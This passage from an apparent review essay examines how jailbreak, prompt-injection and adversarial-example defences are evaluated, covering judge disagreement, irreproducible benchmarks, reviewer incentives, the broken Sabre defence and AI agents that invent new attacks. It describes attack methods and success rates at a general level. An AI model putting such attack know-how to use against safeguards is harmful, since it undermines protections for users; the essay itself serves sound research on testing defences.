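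Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran another controlled comparison in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. They reviewed 272 studies and sorted the attacks, defences and weaknesses they found by how they work. They then tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models under the same conditions, with 100 requests and three judges.

They describe every result by the combination that produced it:

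$$\langle M, A, D, S, J \rangle$$

where $M$ is the target model, $A$ the attack, $D$ the defence, $S$ the sample of requests and $J$ the judge. Each part includes its settings, such as the helper model that writes an attack's prompts. To compare two attacks directly, a researcher has to keep the other four parts the same. Some attacks and defences need access to a model's internals, so not every combination was possible. That left 1,662 combinations, including those without an attack or a defence.

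The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each response without seeing the request. The other judges were HarmBench's classifier and a list of refusal phrases. For one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, the choice of judge changed the conclusion. RPO raised the average attack success rate by 3.2 points according to the main judge, but lowered it by 0.8 points according to HarmBench's classifier and by 2.0 points according to the phrase list. The 0.8-point reduction could easily be due to chance. A team could therefore present RPO as harmful, useless or mildly helpful, depending on which judge it used.

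The judge also changed part of a ranking when Hong and colleagues tested an attack called ABJ with four helper models. They saved the target model Qwen3-8B's responses and graded them in three ways. HarmBench's classifier needs a description of the harmful behaviour to look for, so the researchers gave it the original request in one test and the attacker's full prompt in another.

| Helper model | ASR, main judge | ASR, HarmBench judge with original request | ASR, HarmBench judge with attack prompt |
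|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61.0% | 18.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 10.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 3.0% | 83.0% |

Vicuna was the best helper in the first two columns and the third best in the last. The other three kept the same order throughout, so the ranking was more stable than the ASRs. Changing only the HarmBench judge's input moved the ASR by 71 to 87 points. Hong and colleagues didn't check the judges against human judgments, so the experiment doesn't establish which column is closest to the truth.

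Rankings of whole families of attacks were also unstable. On models with hidden internals, attacks that disguise a request, for example by encoding it, appeared to have a 2.3-point advantage. When Hong and colleagues left out one attack, CodeChameleon, this became a 1.7-point disadvantage. A claim that one approach works better than another may therefore depend on a single strong example.

The models are also hard to rank, because a model can resist an attack by failing to understand it. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when Hong and colleagues sent them unchanged, but to 24.8% on average after an attack had rewritten them. Some of the rewritten requests were puzzles that the model couldn't solve. An attacker could still ask directly, so the lower ASR under attack doesn't make the model safe.

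### When the same name covers different methods

A benchmark has to reproduce every method it tests, so even a matched comparison can go wrong if it reproduces one incorrectly. Hong and colleagues test a perplexity filter that uses the target model to score its own possible responses. The filter returns the response with the lowest perplexity, or a refusal if none is low enough. The paper they cite for it describes a different defence, which uses a separate model to detect suspicious prompts.

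When Fang and colleagues rebuilt Response Attack and ran it on GPT-4o, its two versions scored 96% and 100%. In Hong and colleagues' matched test, it averaged 12.0% on the six models with hidden internals. Both the models and the attack differed between the two tests. The original attack uses a helper model to build a conversation, while Hong and colleagues used one fixed template and a single message. They disclose this change, but a reader who looked up only the attack's name and score could miss it.

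GCG's results also suggest a problem with the implementation or settings. It had full access to the internals of five open models but succeeded only 8.2% of the time on average, while unchanged requests succeeded 36.0% of the time on the same models. Beyer and colleagues had reached 91% with GCG on Llama 2 after they handled one invisible token correctly. Their targets and requests were different, but an attack that does much worse than unchanged requests should still be checked before it is ranked.

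A simple output filter had the lowest attack success rate, 2.7%, of any defence on the models with hidden internals. By default, it replaced a response with a refusal unless it found a refusal phrase in that response. This blocked many harmful answers, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 89.2% to 28.6%.

### Whether benchmark code runs

Two teams that name the same benchmark may also run different code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu and colleagues tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers each spent up to four hours per benchmark, and the study counted the better result.

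Of the 31 benchmarks Chu and colleagues examined, only 39% ran without changes, and another 29% ran after changes. They write that 61% needed modifications, but this includes benchmarks that never ran or had no public code. Thirteen of the 31 concern hallucination, which is outside adversarial machine learning. Of the 18 on jailbreaks and prompt injection, seven ran without changes and another seven ran after changes.

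Common problems included missing version numbers and file paths that existed only on the original computer. Six benchmarks had problems because OpenAI's software library had changed how programs call its models. One of the two researchers rewrote the calls, and the other added code to make the old calls work or altered the library itself. These different fixes could lead to different attack success rates, but Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

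They also examined which benchmarks other researchers adopt, relying mainly on citations per day because they had no record of actual use. Benchmarks with a more prominent author tended to receive more citations. The rank correlation between citations and the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors, a measure of how often others cite a researcher's work, was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Benchmarks with runnable code also received more citations than those without accessible code, but measures of how well the code was written and maintained showed no significant relationship with citations.

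These correlations don't show that researchers choose a benchmark because its authors are well known. Prominent authors may produce better benchmarks, and a paper can cite a benchmark without using it. The study had only 27 public code repositories to analyse, so it could have missed a moderate link between code quality and adoption. Well-written code also doesn't guarantee a good test, since the benchmark can still contain harmless requests or a poor judge.

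### What "state of the art" can mean

For image classifiers, "state of the art" can have a fairly definite meaning. A model is state of the art if it has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, and under any stronger attack that others have tried on it, for a given set of images and a given limit on how much an attack may change each one. It may still not be the most robust model, because a better attack could change the ranking.

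Jailbreak papers give much less support for rankings across papers. Half of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt had published attack success rates (ASRs) between 90% and 100%, and the rebuilt results typically differed by about 6 points, which can change the order of attacks within that range. TAP and EquaCode were both tested on AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the target and GPT-4 as the judge. TAP's ASR was 94.0% as published and 86.0% when rebuilt, while EquaCode's was 87.1% as published and 96.0% when rebuilt, so their order reversed even though the main conditions were nominally the same.

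A jailbreak paper can support the claim that its attack had the highest attack success rate (ASR) among the attacks the team ran itself, on named versions of the target models, with the same requests, judge and attempt budget. The lead also has to be larger than the variation between runs. If the team copies a rival attack's ASR from another paper, a small lead is almost no evidence that the new attack is better, and a large one may come from a different judge or helper model.

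For a defence, the corresponding claim is that it had the lowest ASR against the strongest attacks anyone has tried on it, with a stated loss of performance in ordinary use. This claim is always provisional, because a better attack may raise one defence's ASR far more than another's.

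## Why weak evaluations are written and published

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defences that their designers had tested and reviewers at leading conferences had accepted. In an essay about that study, Carlini wrote that weak evaluations keep getting published because sound testing is hard, few reviewers can check it, and authors gain nothing by breaking their own defence.

### Carlini's three causes

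Testing a defence is hard partly because it takes a security mindset, which Carlini says doesn't come easily to people trained in machine learning. They usually measure how a model does on typical inputs, while a tester has to think like someone who wants the model to fail. Rando and colleagues argue that it is even harder to test defences for language models.

The second cause is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Carlini counted between 50 and 100 defence submissions at each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, so some were bound to go to people who had never tested a defence. If half of a conference's reviewers could recognise a weak attack and each paper got three reviewers at random, one paper in eight, or about nine out of 75, would get no reviewer who could. If four in five reviewers could, the expected number would be less than one.

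The third cause is the authors' incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that conferences rarely accept. Carlini doesn't think anyone sets out to run a bad evaluation. But strong attacks take time to develop, and authors can easily spend that time on something else if no reviewer asks for such attacks.

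He also blames reviewers. In his experience, they accept a defence paper only if it claims to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and reject good papers with narrower claims. He believes that any paper with strong results under every threat model is wrong, so this preference favours incorrect papers. A post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog about computer hardware research, similarly criticises reviewers who see no point in publishing a defence that has a weakness.

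This account is one experienced researcher's testimony, but parts of it can be compared with what authors did. Tramèr and colleagues found that a third of defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, so authors evidently adopted these tests when the field began to expect them. Reviewers find it much harder to tell whether an adaptive attack is good than whether a paper includes one, and many of the attacks were weak.

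Some of the mistakes also seem too simple to blame on the difficulty of evaluation. The ensemble-diversity team ran PGD for only ten steps, although running it for longer takes no special skill. This fits Carlini's point about incentives, since a team that disliked its result would probably have looked for a fault in the test. But it also fits ordinary carelessness, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

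Researchers can benefit from breaking their own defence after publishing it. The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues broke several defences, including one that a member of the team had co-authored, and the rest of the team had no reason to think less of him for it. Researchers have the least incentive to break their own defence before publication, when a successful attack would leave them without a paper.

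### How selection fills the literature with broken defences

Most published defences might not work even if every author were honest and most failures were caught before publication. Suppose researchers propose 100 defences and only five work. If testing and peer review catch 70% of the 95 failures and never reject a working defence, about 28 failed defences are published along with the five that work. About 85% of published defences would then be failures.

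In general, if a share $w$ of proposals work and testing catches a share $d$ of the failures, then

$$\text{share of published defences that are broken} = \frac{(1-w)(1-d)}{(1-w)(1-d)+w}.$$

With five working defences in every 100 proposals, the results are as follows:

| Failures caught | Broken defences published | Working defences published | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 5 | 95% |
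| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 70% | 28.5 | 5 | 85% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 5 | 16% |

Testing has to catch almost 95% of the broken defences before half of the published ones work. Reviewers' preference for impressive results makes the problem worse. Suppose that testing catches 70% of the broken defences. Suppose also that reviewers accept half of the remaining broken ones, which report spectacular accuracy, but only a fifth of the working ones, which report modest gains. About 14 broken defences and one working defence would then be published, so 93% of the published defences would be broken.

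These numbers are invented, and a real failure rate can't show which part of the process is at fault. Seven of the nine unproven defences at ICLR 2018 (78%) failed when retested. The formula gives that share if 5% of proposals work and testing catches 82% of the failures, but also if 20% work and testing catches only 12.5%. In the first case, the main problem would be the difficulty of building robust classifiers, and in the second, it would be poor testing.

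### What reviewers look for

*Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 21 people who had reviewed papers for leading computer security conferences. When asked what criteria they used, 19 mentioned novelty, nine mentioned correctness and seven mentioned the quality of the evaluation.

Some of the other twelve may have taken correctness for granted, since the question was open-ended. The interviews also covered computer security in general, and only two of the 21 interviewees listed machine learning or AI security among their research interests. The interviews took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before the language-model literature existed.

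The interviews give some support to Carlini's second cause. Four reviewers said they often give a high-level judgement of papers outside their area, because they don't have time to learn the state of the art. Two others said that such a paper probably doesn't belong at the conference. Inexpert reviewers may therefore reject sound papers as well as accept weak ones.

Six of the 21 complained that decisions on middling papers are close to random. Some pointed out that authors can exploit this by resubmitting a rejected paper, nearly unchanged, to one conference after another until one accepts it. One reviewer, who had also chaired a conference's review process, found it hard to blame people whose jobs depend on publishing.

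Resubmission can undo much of the benefit of peer review. In the earlier example, suppose the designers' own tests catch half of the 95 failures and reviewers catch 40% of the rest, for a total of 70%. If designers resubmit each rejected paper to up to two more conferences, and each conference decides independently, all three will reject only 6.4% of the broken defences submitted. About 44 broken defences will be published instead of 28, and 90% of published defences will be broken.

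Reviewers also have more papers to read than they used to. The four leading security conferences received a total of 3,039 submissions in 2020, according to Soneji and colleagues. USENIX Security, one of the four, received 2,385 in 2025. In *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, Doupé (2025) quotes the USENIX Security chairs as saying that six people each co-authored at least 20 of those submissions, and that one of them co-authored 39.

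Some reviewers do look closely at how authors define their claims. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a reviewer's blog post about a leading security conference, complains that many submissions treated the threat model as a formality. The post advises authors to stop if they are describing the threat model in two vague sentences.

### Sabre

The clearest example of these problems is Sabre, a defence that filters an image to remove an attacker's changes. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), another of the four leading security conferences.

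Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the Sabre paper's own figures showed something was wrong. One showed Sabre with more than 60% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can score much above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits.

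In another result, Sabre had 83% accuracy on ordinary images and 94% on images under attack. The designers replied that Sabre removes noise from the images, which makes them easier to classify. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

Carlini traced Sabre's results to gradient masking, which came from a bug in the designers' test code. He reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) that correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

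When Carlini told the designers, they said their first code release was incomplete and sent him a new version. It included a component that their paper hadn't described. They said the component wasn't fundamental to the method and a conference paper had no room for every detail. Carlini replied that if Sabre needed the component to work, the paper should have described it, and if Sabre didn't need it, adding it couldn't fix the defence. The new version also had a bug, and correcting one line of code broke the defence again.

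The designers then said that Sabre needed a further change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the code or a description of the change, but received neither. He also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but learned nothing new from several exchanges with them. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, and Diallo presented the paper there as planned. In late May the designers sent a third version, with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

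This history comes from Carlini, who was part of the dispute, and the designers and chairs might describe their exchanges differently. The technical claims are easier to check because they concern published figures and code. Nothing in his account suggests that the designers acted dishonestly, and they may have believed each time that they had found the problem.

The case also complicates Carlini's explanation that expert reviewers are scarce, because a reviewer needed no experience of attacking classifiers to see that 60% was impossible. The 2019 guide to testing defences had already explained the grey-square argument. Carlini suggests that the reviewers either couldn't do the work correctly or were too overworked to do it. He thinks that people don't realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. If they did, a reviewer from another field would treat a claim of success like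 a claimed solution to a famous mathematical problem and ask an expert to check it.

Carlini describes a similar failure in a paper from the same conference a year earlier. The paper reported an attack success rate of only about 30% when an attacker could change each pixel by 2.5, although a change of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other. It also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image would still fail to fool the classifier. Carlini picked these two papers because their mistakes were so obvious, which means they don't show how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

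### What attack authors gain

Attack papers are more common than defence papers at security conferences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found 88 adversarial machine learning papers at the four leading conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only 24 of them considered defences.

Javier Rando, who has himself published attacks on language models, thinks jailbreak research now rewards the wrong thing. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he compares it to the long competition for higher ImageNet scores. He complains that many papers take a known weakness, such as models' willingness to play a role, and find a variation that raises the ASR by a few points. He also observes that people who test defences still use the original GCG attack instead of its slightly improved successors, which suggests that the improvements have little practical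 value.

Colleagues who read his post disagreed with parts of it. Some argued that small improvements draw people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to larger advances. Rando largely accepts this, but thinks the same people could learn as much from more promising problems. Others pointed out that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share the responsibility.

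If reviewers do favour high ASRs, authors can obtain them in several ways without reporting a false number. Some of these methods are much easier to notice than others.

| Choice that can raise an attack's ASR or its lead | Who could notice |
|---|---|
| Testing on an old or easily attacked model | Anyone who checks when the model came out |
| Giving the new attack more tries than the baseline | Any reader, if the paper states both budgets |
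| Including requests that aren't harmful | Someone who reads the test set |
| Using a lenient judge | Someone who can obtain the responses and regrade them |
| Tuning the baseline poorly | Someone who reruns it, such as its designers |
| Reporting only the best of several runs | Usually only the team itself |

A reviewer who reads only the paper can spot the first problem and perhaps the second. Finding the others takes extra work that few people have a reason to do. If a rival team reruns the attack and gets a lower attack success rate, it can present the result as a success for its own method. A company whose model is the target can fix the weakness without publishing anything.

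Retesting an attack is also less conclusive than retesting a defence, because a lower ASR may come from a change to the target model or a mistake in the code. This may help explain why the best-known retests are of defences. The jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt suggest that the main concern is how teams choose test conditions, not whether they report results accurately.

Established conventions can counteract these incentives by leading authors to accept tests that are less favourable to them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, papers that propose attacks on image classifiers usually try to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Papers that propose defences usually let the attacker succeed with any wrong label, which is harder to prevent. Jailbreak research has no equally settled convention for attempt budgets or judges.

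### What retesters gain

Retesters have incentives too, and many of the best-known retests come from a small group of people. Carlini co-wrote the 2017, 2018 and thirteen-defence studies of image classifiers and the 2025 study of language-model defences. Tramèr co-wrote the thirteen-defence and 2025 studies. If they shared a mistaken idea of what counts as a fair test, it could affect several studies. Croce and Hein, who worked separately, also found that most published figures were too high, which gives some reassurance.

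Some retesters work for companies that sell language models, which might benefit if outside defences look weak and customers rely on the companies' own protections. The published results show little sign of this incentive. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, reported an ASR of 90% against Google's own filter. But a company can stop its employees from publishing a result, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

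More generally, a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. If someone tests 20 defences, breaks 12 and publishes only those 12, readers will see a perfect record. Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defences, but that figure doesn't include any he tried and failed to break. Conferences reasonably don't want failed attempts, since failure may only mean that the attack was weak. The 2018 and thirteen-defence studies largely avoid this selection bias because their authors chose the defences before they knew the results.

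Retesters can also make mistakes. The 2018 study reported breaking Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reported that the retesters had rebuilt SAP incorrectly and made it weaker. The original attack didn't work on the correct version, but a new attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion that SAP could be broken still held.

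Even a successful retest can be difficult to publish. In the public reviews of the thirteen-defence study, one reviewer objected that the technical part wasn't new because Tramèr and colleagues had used existing techniques. The same reviewer questioned how much the paper added, since earlier work had already shown that such defences fail. Another reviewer, a self-described security expert, considered the study important because it showed the low quality of the defence papers that conferences accept. NeurIPS accepted the study after the reviewers discussed it and came to agree on its value.

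This is only one set of reviews, and the paper was accepted. But the objection suggests that researchers have less incentive to report simple mistakes, because the simpler the mistake in a defence, the less there is to publish about it. Carlini calls his attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting". The thirteen-defence study covered many defences and taught readers how to test them, while someone who finds one bug in one paper has much less to offer a conference.

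Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could break defences like Sabre, and he is surprised that dozens aren't racing to do it. In 2024 he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defence from a leading security conference before he did.

Automation could make up for some of the missing volunteers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break image defences without help. The best combination of AI agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to run them and publish the results.

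### What happens after a defence is broken

A broken defence can remain in the scientific record. DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, appeared at S&P in 2019, and other researchers later found that its evaluation was flawed. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the paper was still in the conference proceedings in 2022, and they were glad it was, because the field had learned from the mistakes.

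There is a reasonable case for leaving such papers in place, since most security defences eventually fail and a failed one may still contain a useful idea. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't consider the techniques they broke worthless. But a reader who finds only the original paper may believe its numbers. Conferences can attach corrections, and USENIX (2024) published errata with that year's security proceedings, although this doesn't show that it issues them for broken defences.

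Some designers correct the record themselves, as Meta-SecAlign's designers did when they revised their paper. Only a systematic count across all the retested papers would show how often designers or conferences issue corrections, and whether researchers stop citing a defence after someone breaks it.

Designers also risk more criticism if they share their code. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only about half of the 88 papers they studied had released code, and they suspect that fear of criticism is part of the reason. That is a guess, and they accept that some teams have legitimate reasons to withhold code. But all thirteen teams in the 2020 study had published their code or supplied it on request, and Carlini found the bug in Sabre because its designers had released theirs. Without the code, the impossible figures would still have been in the paper, but their cause would have been much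 harder to find.

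## Proposed remedies and how they have fared

Some researchers have proposed better ways to test attacks and defences, and others think the field should study different problems. A remedy is more likely to last if it changes what authors gain from a strict test.

A simple model shows what would have to change. Suppose that publishing a defence is worth $b$ to its designers. A strict test costs them $c$ in time and computation, and it has a probability $q$ of breaking the defence, which would leave them with nothing to publish. If they run a weak test instead, reviewers reject the paper with probability $r$, and the designers face an expected loss $L$ from someone breaking the defence later. On average, the strict test pays if

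$$(1-q)\,b - c \;>\; (1-r)\,b - L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r\,b + L \;>\; q\,b + c .$$

Seven of the nine unproven defences at ICLR 2018 failed when retested, so suppose $q$ is 0.8. If $c$ and $L$ were negligible, strict testing would benefit designers only if reviewers rejected more than 80% of weakly tested papers. The model leaves out the designers' wish to be right, which surely matters to many of them. But it suggests that a remedy can work by making reviewers stricter, tests easier to run or later exposure more likely, or by letting designers publish defences that failed.

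### The 2019 guidelines

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences. Several of the checks are for faults in the attack, because a faulty attack can make a weak defence look strong.

One check is to raise the limit on the change until the attack always succeeds. Suppose a team tests a classifier with ten equally common labels and gets these invented results:

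| Limit on the change | 0 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 90% | 62% | 58% | 57% | 57% |

No classifier can score more than 10% at 128/255, as with Sabre's grey squares. The 57% therefore means that the attack is missing changes that would fool the classifier, so the team can't trust its 62% at the usual limit either.

Another check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the search stopped too early. The guide reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence needed a million. It also notes that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The ten-step test of the ensemble-diversity defence would almost certainly have failed this check.

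A third check is to run the attack on something it ought to beat. If a defence relies on randomness, the team can fix one random draw and attack that version. A team with a new attack can try it on defences that others have already broken, or on a deliberately weakened model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defence is very weak evidence that the defence works.

Testing improved after 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues gave guidelines of this kind some of the credit. But five of the thirteen defences they got past date from 2020, the year after the guide. They found that papers commonly reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adjusting it for the new one. Carlini and colleagues had foreseen this problem and opened their checklist with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless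 defence could pass every check, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, doesn't pass them all.

The guide also asked authors to release their code and trained models. This could save a lot of work, since the researchers who retested the ICLR 2018 defences had spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. But old code often stops working. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues collected defences for AutoAdvExBench, their test of AI agents. They found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code running for only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions.

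The guide probably made reviewers more likely to reject a paper with no adaptive attack, but it did less about papers with a weak one. The first two checks could help reviewers spot weak attacks, because reviewers can read the resulting figures without knowing how to attack a classifier. But in 2024, reviewers accepted Sabre's paper even though it contained an impossible figure of this kind.

### Whether a tool can replace a tailored attack

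A tool that automatically adapted attacks to each defence would make strict tests easier to run and leave designers less room to choose a weak one. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated", can test every defence thoroughly, because someone can always build a defence that stops a particular attack without being robust. AutoAttack, the standard package, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also couldn't be used directly on many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

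A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presented A³, a tool that automates part of the work. The researchers noticed that experts mostly build adaptive attacks from familiar parts, so they designed the tool to choose from a set of attack methods, quantities to optimise, and ways around components that block the gradient.

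A³ first looks for components of the defence it can remove or replace with a smooth approximation. It then tries 64 combinations from the menu on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left. Next, it searches for a second attack that works on the images the first one missed, and then a third. On one graphics card, the search took between 40 minutes and 26 hours per defence.

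Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. Against ten of them, A³ found adversarial examples for an extra 3.0% to 50.8% of the images compared with AutoAttack. The table shows some of the results, all for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five adversarially trained models from RobustBench | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Image transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
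| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, usual time limit | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| The same defence, longer time limit | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| A defence with a detector, three attacks in sequence | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same defence, eight attacks in sequence | 77.64% | 26.87% |

The two largest gains came from giving A³ more resources than usual. Against k-winners-take-all, the attack it found with the longer time limit ran for 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. With the usual limit, the gain was only 1.35 points, which would have reduced the headline count from ten defences to nine. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation as well as better attacks. On the five adversarially trained models, the two tools never differed by more than 0.08 points, which makes it more credible that those models are robust.

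Yao and colleagues also compared A³ with experts. Experts had cut the accuracy of one version of k-winners-take-all to 0.16%. A³ cut it to 2.31%, even with the experts' method removed from its menu. Against a detector that experts had reduced to 0%, A³ got accuracy down to 3.07%. Against the defence in the last two rows of the table, the designers' own best attack had left 31.6%, so A³ did better with eight attacks. In all three cases, either attack would lead a reader to much the same verdict on the defence.

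The two papers disagree less than it seems. Yao and colleagues accept that their set of attack components will never be complete, and in 2021 they thought that finding truly new attacks could not be fully automated. Tramèr and colleagues don't deny that a tool can break a defence. But a tool may fail to break one only because it lacks the right component.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a general attack on language models that only needs to send messages to the target. They report that, without being adapted to the defence, it did considerably better than earlier methods against a model trained with Circuit Breakers and protected by a separate detector. They present it as a step towards a standard test of the kind that has made results more reliable in the past. As with AutoAttack, though, designers could tune their defences against it.

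### AI agents as testers

An AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of attacks. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests agents on 51 implementations of image defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if the agent's attack cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

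In the March 2025 version of the study, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. An agent designed for the task, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. The higher scores mentioned earlier, 37% and 87%, come from the final version later that year.

In the March results, the agent ran 31 of the 51 research defences in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Many of the failures therefore came from old software rather than strong defences. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

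Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't prove the original defence is broken, since they simplified some defences and may have used poor settings. These scores also come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what late-2026 models can do.

Newer results on language models show that the limit Yao and colleagues saw in 2021 no longer holds, at least for attacks with access to a model's internals. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and a fixed amount of computation, and the agents found new methods that outperformed all of them. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new method reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 80% against the open model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, while existing methods stayed below 50%. Against a large version of Meta-SecAlign, the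 new methods reached 100% and existing ones 82%.

*Claudini* proposes that surviving attacks by research agents should be the minimum test for any new defence. This is sensible, but a defence's designers would still choose the agent and how long it runs. In the Gemini 4 Argon results, a weak attacking model failed every time where a strong one succeeded a third of the time.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the number of rounds. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three language models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. The attacker could learn from earlier responses, while the target met each message afresh. The success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the first round counted, and between 7.9% and 16.8% over 15 rounds. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also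 had three times as many contests, so the gain may not come from using different models.

*AutoPI* (2026) argues that a test can overstate robustness if it leaves out a whole way of writing injections, even when the attacker adapts well within the ways it tries. The paper therefore recommends measuring how many distinct kinds of injection an attacker can make work, as well as how often the attacker succeeds.

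Designers also decide what to do when an automated attack fails. *APEX* (2026), a defence for agents, tried AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on one model and found them little better than the original fixed ones. It left the results out of its adaptive tests because the attacks put too little pressure on the defence. *RAISED* also declines to count a failed attack as evidence. Both decisions are better than presenting a weak attack as a strong one, and both papers disclose what happened. But neither team had much reason to look for an attack that would work. *APEX* reports an attack success rate of 0% under other adaptive attacks on two benchmarks, and readers have to judge whether those were any stronger.

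Agents change the incentives more when people other than a defence's designers run them. If anyone else can use an agent to test a new defence for a few dollars in the week it comes out, the designers have good reason to test it first.

### Reporting more than one number

Chouldechova and colleagues end their paper with four recommendations for teams that want to compare attack success rates:

- State what the number measures, including who the attacker is and what counts as success.
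- Compare only estimands that would support the claim, which rules out giving one attack 392 tries and another a single try.
- Check that answering each test request really would break the stated rule.
- Report the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack method, and correct for them if they differ much.

They add that readers usually can't correct a poor comparison afterwards unless the team that made it kept very detailed records. They ran their own experiments because existing records weren't enough.

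Others recommend reporting the distribution of accuracies along with the average. Suppose four defended classifiers each have 80% clean accuracy. One attacking agent lowers all four to 60%, while another lowers one to 0% and leaves the rest at 80%. The average is 60% both times, but only the second agent has reduced any classifier's accuracy to zero. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask users of AutoAdvExBench to plot the accuracy of every defence in sorted order.

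For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* suggests breaking results down by how precisely the user states the task. An injected recommendation has little chance of changing what a shopping assistant buys if the user has named a particular kettle, but if the user asks for whichever kettle a web page recommends, the page's content determines the purchase. *AutoDojo* found that attack success rates rose sharply on vague tasks, even with strong filters. Jain and colleagues likewise found that similar overall rates hid opposite weaknesses, with some models worse at keeping secrets and others worse at recognising who had the authority to give an instruction.

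These recommendations take little work compared with the experiments, but they can hurt the team that follows them. A team that reports its judge's errors for each method may find that half its lead disappears, while a rival that reports a single ASR keeps its full lead. Conferences could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same figures from everyone. Reviewers would also find it easier to check whether two budgets are equal than whether an attack is strong.

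Narisetty and colleagues come closest to making a failed defence a useful result. They propose a protocol for testing defences such as Progent, which check an agent's actions against rules. The attacker knows the rules, and the tester records the attack success rate, how much ordinary work the agent still completes, and how often it asks the user for approval. Their plan also states why either outcome would be worth knowing. If the defences hold against a strong attack, that is evidence that they are better than earlier filters, and if they fall, the field is repeating an old mistake.

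Their approach would suit a change in how conferences choose papers, though they don't suggest one. Some journals in psychology and medicine accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. If conferences did this for defences, designers could run a strict test without risking the paper's acceptance, and the term $q\,b$ would drop out of the inequality. This would be harder to arrange in a field where a team can run a quick test in an afternoon and learn the likely result before submitting a plan.

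### Realistic threats

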